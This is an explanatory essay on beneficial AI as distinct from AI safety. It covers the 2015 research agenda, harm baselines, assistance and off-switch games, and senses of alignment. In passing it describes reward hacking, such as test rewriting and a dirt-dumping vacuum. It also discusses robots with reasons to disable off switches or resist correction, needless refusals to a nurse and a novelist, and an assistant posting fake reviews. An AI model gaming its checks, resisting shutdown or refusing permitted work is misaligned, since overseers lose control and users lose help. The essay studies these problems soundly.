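# Beneficial AI as a research agenda distinct from AI safety

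## What "beneficial AI" has meant since 2015

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence that leaves people, or anyone else who can gain or lose by it, better off than they would be under some stated alternative, called the baseline. A translation app on a hospital ward looks beneficial if the baseline is no interpreter, but much less so if the baseline is a trained human interpreter. The phrase became the name of a research goal in January 2015. Researchers have used it loosely since then, sometimes for AI that merely does no harm and sometimes for AI that benefits all of humanity.

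Beneficial AI is easily confused with three related terms. One is AI safety, which is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. An uplift study, for instance, measures how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists such studies among its priorities for biological and chemical security. "Safety" can also mean a property of a system. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), a safe system is one that avoids causing unintended harm.

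Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values people intend. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes is misaligned, even if it rewrites them skilfully. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the system should keep doing what we want as it becomes more capable. In practice, people use the term more loosely. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one current conception in which an aligned system is one that reliably carries out its users' tasks. Under that conception, alignment is hard to distinguish from capability.

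Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not doing it is good. Bengio and colleagues report that the cyber skills of new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Those skills can help defenders patch the software or intruders break into it, so the increase alone doesn't show whether the skills are beneficial.

### The agenda of 2015

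The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. On 11 January it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, including all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Four days later Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's programme, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots recorded. More than 11,000 people eventually signed the letter.

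The letter is short, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out its programme at length in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that serve any purpose equally well, and argued that progress had made it timely to study how to maximise AI's benefit to society as well as how to make it more capable.

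The letter's signatories left open what counts as a benefit. They explained "robust and beneficial" with the phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." In the longer document, the same phrase follows a slightly different idea, that AI should be beneficial to society and also robust, in the sense of guaranteeing the benefits. On that reading, the document defines only robustness.

The agenda has six headings across two parts. The short-term part is about systems then in use or expected soon, and the long-term part is about systems that might one day outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

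| Heading | A typical question | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | When, and in what order, will jobs become automated? | Yes | No |
| Law and ethics | Who is liable when a self-driving car causes a death? | Yes | No |
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Yes | Yes |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Yes | Yes |
| Security | How can I stop outsiders from manipulating the system? | Yes | Yes |
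| Control | I built the system wrong; can I fix it? | Yes | Yes |

The long-term half of the paper drops the headings for economics and law and keeps only robustness. This is a little strange, since questions about income and purpose would be most pressing if a machine could do most human work. But Russell and colleagues warned that their examples were not exhaustive, so the gap may only reflect which topics they already had ideas about.

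Even the economic part is mostly about harm, including which workers will lose out, how far automation will widen inequality and which markets it will disrupt. It also covers which policies would help heavily automated societies flourish, given that unemployment is not the same as leisure and tends to go with unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation, and whether GDP per head would capture the gains and losses of such an economy. A longer version of the agenda, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, takes flourishing more seriously than anything else from that year's effort. It includes questions about which low-employment societies suffer less or even prosper, and about what has made life happy or meaningful for groups, such as aristocrats, who never had to work.

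In the legal part, Russell and colleagues suggested that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. Liability law could therefore keep a life-saving technology off the road, and better verification of the car would not solve that problem.

On the technical side, benefit comes up most directly under validity. Verification proves that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can still fail to be beneficial, because the assumptions may be false of the real world or the requirements may be the wrong ones. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second failure with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, when its designers should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can also empty its container,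 its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

A proof of correctness can't catch this mistake. Engineers would also have to prove that a system satisfying ψ is beneficial, and nobody knows how to define "beneficial" formally. Russell and colleagues treated what counts as "good behavior" in each domain as an ethical question on which engineers can advise, because cost and reliability limit the standards a machine can apply.

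Good behavior is harder to specify for systems that act across many domains. Nobody could write a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) that captured a whole body of law, and the law itself relies on human interpreters who already share its background values. Rewarding a system for good conduct may also fail, because a capable enough system may try to seize control of the reward signal. Russell and colleagues therefore pointed to methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's preferences from their behavior. Satisfying those preferences may or may not do people good. Under the heading of control, they added a problem that is purely one of safety. A system designed to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish once it is off.

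### Asilomar, 2017

The institute's next conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, was titled Beneficial AI. Its programme, given in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), devoted a full afternoon to economics, covering how to grow prosperity through automation without leaving people short of income or purpose. The afternoon ended with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on what makes people happy. The institute's workshop for grant-holders, which had just finished, was more technical. Judging by the session titles, 18 of the 26 grant-winner talks were on technical subjects such as value learning, verification and control. Most of the others dealt with governance, ethics and education, and no session was on economics. The number of talks is only a crude measure of how the money was distributed, but it fits the pattern of the agenda.

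The conference produced the 23 principles published as the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The first is that the goal of AI research should be to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial ..." Safety is the sixth principle and value alignment the tenth. The fourteenth is that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible, and the fifteenth is that the prosperity it creates should reach all of humanity. The drafters evidently thought a system could be safe without sharing its gains. They still treated safety as part of benefit, since the second principle, on funding research into beneficial use, lists robustness first, followed by prosperity, law and the choice of values.

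People who accepted the first principle disagreed about the word "beneficial". The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, that it means different things to different people and that one can rarely benefit everybody. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, liked the word for much the same reason, because anyone who uses it has to say who benefits and what comes first. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy saw the issue as alignment. He argued that most possible minds would be indifferent to human values or worse, so aiming at humanity's goals is the only way to get much benefit and avoid catastrophe. Lin's objection applies here too, because one can rarely serve everybody's goals. Conn closed by announcing new grants for AI that is beneficial and robust "in the sense that the benefits are somewhat guaranteed",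 where the qualifier "somewhat" was new since 2015.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a third document from the same month, names both aims in its title. Richard Mallah wrote it as input for the conference and described the purpose as "creating systems that do what is good rather than just what is powerful." He also remarked that people sometimes call safety, robustness and beneficence together "AI safety" for short. His chapters reflect this usage. They cover foundations, verification, validation, security and control, with no chapter on beneficence and none of the economic and legal headings of 2015. The material closest to beneficence is philosophical or technical: how to combine the preferences of many people, how to act under moral uncertainty, and how a machine might learn values.

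### The word in 2026

Safety later became a field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it from Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned these concerns into five technical problems, including reward hacking and safe exploration. Russell and Tegmark now sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its four research areas are assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them, and making society resilient to failures and misuse. When Bengio and colleagues discuss AI agents in the economy, they worry mainly that unreliable agents hold back adoption.

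The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) acknowledges that AI is already useful in healthcare, science and education, but focuses on risks, its stated subject. No document of similar standing has addressed the "beneficial" half of the 2015 phrase. Alignment research has not filled the gap, since most of it also concerns safety, as *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes.

At OpenAI, "beneficial" has acquired a narrower, technical use. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) treat it as a set of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risk and openness to correction, that a developer can train into a model. They had a language model generate realistic conversations in twelve domains, from medicine to law, each with criteria for a good response. They then trained a model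 with these conversations as 5% of its reinforcement learning data and compared it with a model trained with the same computing budget on standard data alone.

The trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the gains and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, a model trained only on health conversations still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. This is good evidence that the traits generalise, but weaker evidence that the model benefits people. The evaluations measure the model's answers and conduct, and a high score on a physicians' rubric does not show that a patient's health improved.

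The difference matters more now than it did in 2015, when most of AI's benefits and harms lay in the future. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Researchers could now, in principle, find out whether AI does those people any good.

These documents use "beneficial" in four senses. It can mean that AI is safe, which reverses Mallah's shorthand. It can mean that AI does what people want it to do, as the signatories of 2015 put it. It can mean that AI is good for people's lives, the concern behind the survey's questions about happiness without work. Or it can mean that AI is good for society, with gains that spread as widely as the fourteenth and fifteenth Asilomar principles require. A system can easily be beneficial in one sense but not another. An essay-writing assistant can be harmless and do exactly what a student wants, yet leave the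 student unable to write. A tutoring system that taught the same student superbly would be good for that student's life, but it might do little for society if only rich families could afford it.

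## Benefit is more than the absence of harm

If beneficial AI is just safe AI, a broad enough definition of safety should cover everything people hope for from beneficial AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, offer about as broad a definition as is reasonable. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it has the field's usual aim, to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

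This definition covers work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy, as well as work on AI-assisted terrorism and AI that escapes human control. It also covers deliberate attacks, although *AI Safety vs. AI Security* would assign those to a separate field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would agree with the definition if asked, but argue that the field has two habits that conflict with it.

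One habit in defining AI safety is to attend only, or mainly, to future catastrophes. For example, a 2021 definition by researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI starts from making machine learning "more beneficial" but then emphasizes long-term and rare risks. The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in built systems, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce them. Engineering methods suit a project that tests how a model copes with unfamiliar inputs, but not philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power or a proposal to license models above a certain size, though both of these also aim to reduce harm.

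Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so a definition restricted to catastrophes would separate two problems with the same cause. To show how restrictions can also make it harder to reduce harm, they imagine three research communities. One chooses its projects and experts purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. The two restricted communities automatically pass over some work that would have reduced harm. The unrestricted community could still put catastrophes first if work on them prevented the most harm, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect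 that it doesn't.

The argument against the two habits is good, but the unrestricted community does better partly because, by assumption, it knows which projects will prevent the most harm. Real funders don't, and a crude rule such as "catastrophes first" might serve them better than their own estimates. The argument also assumes that the concept exists to reduce harm. Someone who wanted the concept to help make people better off would have set a different test, which the Safety Conception might not have passed.

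Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that their definition of AI safety leaves out questions of power and legitimacy, which are not naturally questions about harm. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm may deserve an explanation even if it prevents no future harm, and people whom AI has already harmed may deserve justice. The definition also excludes research on systems that promote human flourishing or make new forms of political representation possible. They doubt that any wider definition could be coherent, because it would have to include projects with no common aim.

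So by their own account, safe AI and beneficial AI are different. One could reply that failing to give people a benefit is itself a way of harming them, in which case safety would cover benefits too.

### Harm compared with what?

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. An event harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Let U(a) be how well someone fares after the action actually taken, and U(ā) how well she would have fared after some default action, which serves as the baseline:

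harm = max{0, U(ā) − U(a)}

benefit = max{0, U(a) − U(ā)}

For any one person, at least one of benefit and harm is zero. Averaged over everyone affected, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the overall gain from taking the action instead of the default.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 also has an 80% survival rate, but it cures 80% and kills 20%. Half of the people it kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of patients and benefits 40%, while treatment 1 harms nobody and benefits 30%. Survival rates alone don't show this difference because it depends on what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

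Philosophers have not settled whether the counterfactual comparative account of harm can handle withheld benefits. In the standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which hardly anyone believes. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, tries to defend the account by distinguishing between there being a harm and someone doing harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, in *Doing Harm*, raise three sets of problems for this defence. In *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, Feit accepts the account's implication and argues that such cases are preventive harms. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that his defence does not reconcile the account with ordinary views about why harm matters. *The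 Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* offers a newer repair, which gives priority to the alternatives relevant to the situation.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) change the baseline by comparing a person's outcome with a default level of well-being, which need not result from any particular default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is both worse than an alternative and below the default. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so Batman does not harm him by keeping them. But if Robin had been Batman's caddie for years and received a new set every season, the default would include the clubs, and keeping them would harm him. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip falls below the default in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects tips.

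Beckers and colleagues give no method for choosing the default and regard the room for disagreement as a strength. They describe an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human reader would probably have found, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best available policy. Both sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed. This seems true to how such disputes go, but it also means that whoever chooses the default can largely decide whether an outcome counts as harm.

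### Two diagnostic tools

Suppose doctors working alone miss 100 out of 1,000 diagnoses. Tool A adds no errors and catches none of the misses. Tool B catches 60 of the misses but causes 10 errors the doctors would not have made alone. For simplicity, assume that every wrong diagnosis is equally bad.

| | Errors added (harm) | Misses caught (benefit) | Net benefit | Wrong diagnoses remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
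| Tool A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tool B | 10 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Anyone who counts only harms will choose A, which does nothing, over B. They would also have to rank A equal to a perfect tool that caught all 100 misses and added no errors. B's net benefit is 50 higher than A's.

Many people think that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one of the same size. Richens and colleagues allow for this by giving harm a weight of 1 + λ, where λ is a number they call harm aversion. The score for B becomes 60 − 10(1 + λ), which stays above zero until λ reaches 5. To prefer A, a hospital would have to think that causing one wrong diagnosis is more than six times as bad as preventing one is good. Some doctors might think so, but counting harms alone is much more extreme, because no number of prevented wrong diagnoses could then make up for causing a single one.

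The hospital couldn't work out B's harms from the overall error rate. A fall from 100 wrong diagnoses to 50 would also fit a tool that corrected 50 of those errors and added none, or one that corrected all 100 and added 50 new ones. For diagnosis, researchers can at least ask unaided doctors to read the same scans. The harms of treatment are harder to work out, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave her untreated.

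Now suppose that every hospital has used B for years and someone proposes to withdraw it. With B as the baseline, withdrawal makes 60 patients worse off and 10 better off. If harms and benefits have equal weight, keeping B is still better by 50. But if a hospital gives harm seven times the weight of benefit, its choice depends on whether it already uses B. It would refuse to adopt B, because 60 − 70 is negative. If it already used B, it would refuse even more firmly to withdraw it, because withdrawal would score 10 − 420.

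People's judgements also shift with the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% of another group chose it when the same plans were described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die.

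Withdrawing B harms the 60 patients, because they have good reason to expect the care it provides and so fall below any plausible default without it. It is less clear whether the hospital does this harm or only allows it. According to a test proposed by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if they supplied the protection themselves and it either needs their continued support or has not yet started to work. Otherwise they do harm. By this test, a hospital that stops paying for and maintaining its own copy of B would only be allowing misses, but an intruder who disabled the software would be doing harm. A regulator who banned B looks more like the intruder, unless the regulator acts on the hospital's behalf. Other philosophers reject the test. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett treat every removal of this kind as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless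 treats them all as allowing it.

Making B the baseline also hides the harm to the 10 patients whom it misleads. If the default action is to use B, then using B counts as harming nobody, because the action and the default are the same. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection against Richens and colleagues with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines by prescribing the standard drug, and harms a patient who turns out to have a rare and severe allergy. Measuring harm against a default level of well-being avoids the problem, and safety researchers have good reason to prefer it, because otherwise a tool's harms would no longer be counted once everyone used it.

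The case for B does not really depend on calling its absence a harm. Most moral philosophers accept both a duty not to harm and a duty to help, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*. The duty not to harm is stricter, since people owe it to everyone impartially and breaking it can justify legal punishment. Peter Singer holds that people must prevent bad things whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance, so a hospital that could easily afford B would have to use it. Bernard Gert denies any general duty to help, but accepts duties that come with a role, and a hospital's role is to care for patients. Both could therefore condemn a hospital that turned B down. They would probably disagree about a software company that could build B cheaply and chose not to, because the company has no patients.

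### Three harder cases

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shah and colleagues write, "It is easy to achieve safety if that is the only goal to pursue." Not building AGI, for example, would prevent any harm from it but would also give up its benefits. They say they chose their methods to avoid unduly sacrificing those benefits. They also warn that premature rules can reduce benefits without a matching reduction in harm, and point to airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe. For most risks, they would release a technology in stages and fix problems as they appear. They reserve precaution for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole.

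They cite an estimate that AI would be worth about $13,500 trillion if it raised living standards everywhere to a respectable level for a rich country. The figure depends on a large assumption, and DeepMind has a commercial interest in building AGI. Still, it gives an idea of how much we could miss by counting only harms.

On the counterfactual comparative account, a decision not to build AGI harms everyone who would have gained from it, but on the account of Beckers and colleagues it probably harms nobody, since people do not yet expect those gains. The Safety Conception excludes the loss either way, because it covers harms from AI systems and this loss comes from not building one.

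Suppose a nurse asks a model for the maximum safe dose of a sedative, and the model refuses because a poisoner could use the same answer. The nurse is no worse off than if she had no model. But if her ward has come to rely on the model at night, the refusal could injure a patient, and the Safety Conception can count that as a harm from a deployed system. Most needless refusals are much less serious. A novelist who can't find out how a poison works has lost something, but it would be an exaggeration to say the model has harmed her.

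Whether an action seems beneficial depends on the alternatives considered as well as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its owner, Bob, to avoid a worse crash into a stationary car. The manufacturer had allowed the software only two options in such cases, to hit the fence or do nothing. Bob complains that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. Similarly, refusing a request looks prudent if the only alternative is an answer that anyone can misuse, but less so if the answer could be made available only to hospital staff. Shah and colleagues note that removing a dangerous capability altogether may damage too many good uses, and discuss monitoring and access for vetted users as further protections.

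In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave and asks for conduct that is "safe and beneficial across all circumstances", which makes benefit a requirement in addition to safety. Suppose a team reduced needless refusals to novelists without changing how often the model helped poisoners. That would be useful, and a company might well give the task to its safety team, but the aim of the work would not be to reduce harm.

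**A large gain that rests on harm to a few.** In a variant of the tool B example, 20 of the 1,000 patients have a rare condition that unaided doctors always recognise, and all 10 of B's errors fall on these patients. Their risk of a wrong diagnosis rises from zero to one in two, while the risk for the other 980 falls from about 10% to about 4%. The net benefit is still 50. John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, which adds up gains and losses across everyone affected, would still favour B over A. Harm aversion does not account for the distribution either, because λ applies to the total of 10 errors, whoever suffers them.

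If the errors had fallen at random, every patient's risk would have halved, and each would have had a reason to want B. As it is, the 20 patients have strong reason to object. Quinn argues that if others may injure a person whenever they would gain more than he would lose, then his body belongs to the community and not to him. Quinn's argument concerns what people may do to one another, but Frances Kamm points out that a machine can also violate a victim's moral status.

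In this case the Safety Conception does better than a sum of benefits. Researchers who look for groups that an algorithm serves badly would find the 20 patients, and might advise doctors to ignore B whenever they suspect the rare condition. If that worked, the hospital would keep the 60 catches and avoid the 10 errors. A definition of beneficial AI based only on the total would give nobody a reason to check who the 10 were.

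### Which benefits count as safety

A broad definition of safety can cover any benefit that consists of AI not hurting people, such as fewer errors for those 20 patients. It can also cover keeping a system reliable once people depend on it, because a sudden failure would leave them worse off than they had reason to expect. And it can cover AI that protects people from other AI. For instance, Shah and colleagues want to use AI to patch critical infrastructure before attackers can use AI to exploit it.

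AI safety does not cover relief from harms that AI did not cause. For example, B catches 60 tumours that the doctor would have missed without AI. A missed tumour is a serious harm, but AI did not cause it, so building B is not safety research, while removing B's 10 errors is. AI safety also does not cover gains beyond what people already expect, such as a new drug or a better way for citizens to take part in government.

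One could still argue, as Feit does, that withheld benefits are harms, and then extend "harms from AI" to include decisions not to build or use it. Building B would then count as safety research. So would almost any project that made AI more useful, including much capability research, and the word "safety" would no longer distinguish safety research from other work on AI. A hospital that took the ordinary precaution of waiting a year for better evidence on B would also count as harming 60 patients in every thousand.

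## Beneficial as doing what people want, and which people

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2015 research agenda, has since defined machines as beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives" (*How to make AI that works, for us*, Science Focus).

Russell arrived at his definition by changing "their objectives" to "our objectives." AI researchers had taken an old idea about people, that someone is intelligent if she acts in ways likely to achieve her objectives, and applied it to machines. Machines have no objectives of their own, so engineers supply them. Russell calls this the standard model of AI and thinks it was a mistake, because people can rarely state what they want completely and correctly. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. In *Artificial Intelligence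 and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes how social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks learn to make users more predictable, which may add to political extremism. A more capable algorithm would do this better, so under the standard model extra capability can make the outcome worse.

Under Russell's definition, whether a machine is beneficial depends on what one could expect beforehand, so a machine that takes a sensible risk still counts as beneficial if the result is bad. Like the 2015 open letter, the definition takes people's objectives as they are and does not specify who "we" are.

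### Serving someone whose goals are unknown

Russell proposes three principles for building such machines. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do.

An assistance game formalizes these principles. A human H and a robot R act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on parameters θ. H knows θ, but R has only a probability distribution over θ, which it updates as it observes H. R chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

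*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) illustrates how a robot can learn a person's preferences with the example of a cook who likes a certain amount of butter in her risotto. The robot observes only her choices, such as 6.5 units of butter over 3.5 and 7 over 5, and uses them to estimate how much she would like any other amount. If she knows that the robot is learning, she can choose examples that teach it quickly.

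What people do is imperfect evidence of what they want. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would wrongly infer that a chess player who blundered wanted to lose. The number of possible goals is also enormous. Early assistance games had only a few, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the method to about 10^400 in a building game similar to Minecraft. That is a big technical advance, though a player's goal in a building game is still much simpler than what someone wants from a doctor or a government.

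### The off switch

The best-known result about assistance games concerns a machine's reasons to let people switch it off. Suppose R is considering an action that would be worth +10 to H with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. R can act at once, or it can propose the action and let H veto it. If H knows which case she is in, the expected values are:

act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

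let H decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

R does better by waiting for H's decision, even though it estimates that the action is probably good, because H will veto the action only if it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved the general result. Let U be the value of the action to H, which R does not know. If H approves the action exactly when U is positive, then

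E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting H decide, and the right side is the value of R's better option without her. The two sides are equal if R is sure whether U is positive or negative. If R thinks both are possible, letting H decide is strictly better. The advantage is the smaller of the gains R expects from good cases (8 in the example) and the losses it expects from bad ones (4), so it shrinks towards zero as R becomes certain of U's sign.

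This all assumes that H judges correctly. If she instead makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below one third. The type of mistake matters too. If H approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once, so the veto adds nothing but does no harm. If she blocks every bad action but also half of the good ones, waiting is again worth only 4, and if she blocked more of the good ones, R would do better to act without waiting.

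Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For adults, they use a model in which mistakes are more common when little is at stake. If R's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that H lets an action of value U go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules R's best guess. Waiting helps when R is very uncertain and H's probability of approving an action rises steeply with its value. It stops helping when R strongly expects one answer and H often gives the other.

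An overconfident robot is a more worrying problem than an unreliable human. Suppose the action still has an 80% chance of being good, but R believes the chance is 99%. R then calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and that a perfect veto would raise this to only 9.9. It would bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time, even though, given the true odds, it should defer to someone who errs up to a third of the time. Designers can't simply make R as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what H wants is of little use to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that R produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

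They also assumed that R can learn about U only from H's decision. If R had another way to learn about U, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that a robot with mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality may resist correction even inside a framework designed to prevent such resistance.

### What later work adds

H must also be well informed. If she knew only the 80/20 odds, she would rationally approve the action every time, and her veto would add nothing. Asking her can also do harm. Suppose the facts H can see make the action look dangerous, while R has seen a further fact that makes it safe. H would veto the action, and the +10 would be lost. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can have reason to disable its switch in such situations even if H is perfectly rational. Giving H more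 information sometimes weakens R's reason to defer rather than strengthening it.

Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the game with robots that learn from choices, and proved that a robot has reason to defer to a fallible person only if it is uncertain about what she wants. They then ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never did. Benavoli and colleagues interpret a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which seems too strong for most products, since a spam filter that does not ask about each email has not disabled anything. They also show that asking is not always worth the interruption. In the example above, R should not ask if an interruption would leave H worse off by more than 4.

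In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead gives the machine five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference first and usefulness last. This machine waits for approval however unreliable the overseer is, so it would presumably wait for the toddler too. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and producing a net benefit are logically independent. The example above shows why, since a machine that obeys someone who is always wrong yields 8 − 12 = −4, while one that disables its switch and acts yields +4.

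Nayebi needs two further assumptions to show that obedience leads to benefit. The overseer must veto an action whenever, given what she knows, shutting down would be better, and shutting down must not itself be harmful. The expected benefit is then at least zero. This is a weak guarantee, since acting without permission already yields 4 in the example, but safety research alone cannot provide it because it depends on the quality of the overseer.

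All of these results concern benefit to H. Suppose the action is always worth +10 to H and −20 to her neighbour. H approves it and R carries it out, which is the best possible outcome in the assistance game because only H's payoff counts.

### Six things a machine could align with

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six senses in which an AI system might be aligned. He mostly considers one person and one machine.

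| Aligned with | The system does what | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | its user tells it to do | It takes the words too literally, as happened to Midas |
| Expressed intentions | its user means it to do | The user may intend something foolish or cruel |
| Revealed preferences | its user seems to prefer, going by her behaviour | People make choices that harm them, and people with few opportunities learn to want less |
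| Informed preferences | its user would want if she were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | is objectively best for its user | Something can be good for one person and wrong another, as theft often does |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about the right values and about who should choose them |

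Russell's machine belongs mainly in the third row and partly in the fourth, since it tries to infer what people really prefer despite their mistakes. Gabriel points out that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and that everyday behaviour reveals little about what people would want in an emergency. Preferences also change. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person she will be in 2035 or some average of the two. It might also be easier for a machine to change what she wants than to provide it.

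Cullen O'Keefe argued in 2020 that a system can be aligned in any of the first five senses without being beneficial. The first four concern a particular person's desires, which may be good or bad for the world. The fifth concerns that person's interests, whereas beneficial AI aims to benefit many or all moral patients (beings whose welfare matters). On this view, only the sixth sense makes a system beneficial by definition.

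Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to win back customers from a rival across the street. If it followed his words literally, it might give coffee away. If it understood his intentions, it would know that he wants to make a profit and would like it to post fake reviews about rats in the rival's kitchen. He has posted such reviews before, so his revealed preferences also favor them. He would still want them if fully informed, because he would know that nobody would catch him. They would probably serve his interests too, unless honesty is itself part of living well. Whichever of these reasons led the assistant to post the reviews, they would harm the rival and the customers they misled.

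O'Keefe's conclusion is right about the café, but his premises need some qualifying. The first four senses are limited to one person only because Gabriel chose to start there. A system could instead try to satisfy everyone's informed preferences, and the fake reviews would fail that standard because the rival and the customers would object. Alignment would then be much closer to benefit, but the two could still differ, since well-informed people can agree on something that is bad for animals or for people not yet born.

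The premise about interests depends on how broadly one uses "beneficial". A hearing aid is surely beneficial even if it helps only its wearer and affects nobody else. O'Keefe's point holds when helping one person could leave others worse off.

The claim about values is the weakest. Under Gabriel's definition, an individual or a society decides what the system morally ought to do, and societies have approved of terrible things. A system that helped persecute a minority could be aligned with the values of the majority. Good values do not guarantee benefit either. Gabriel gives the example of a society that could prevent violence by scapegoating an innocent person. A system that refused to help would be doing the right thing, but most people might be worse off.

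O'Keefe also says that AI doesn't have to be well aligned to be beneficial, which seems true. A program trained only to label scans can save lives without pursuing any goal that concerns patients.

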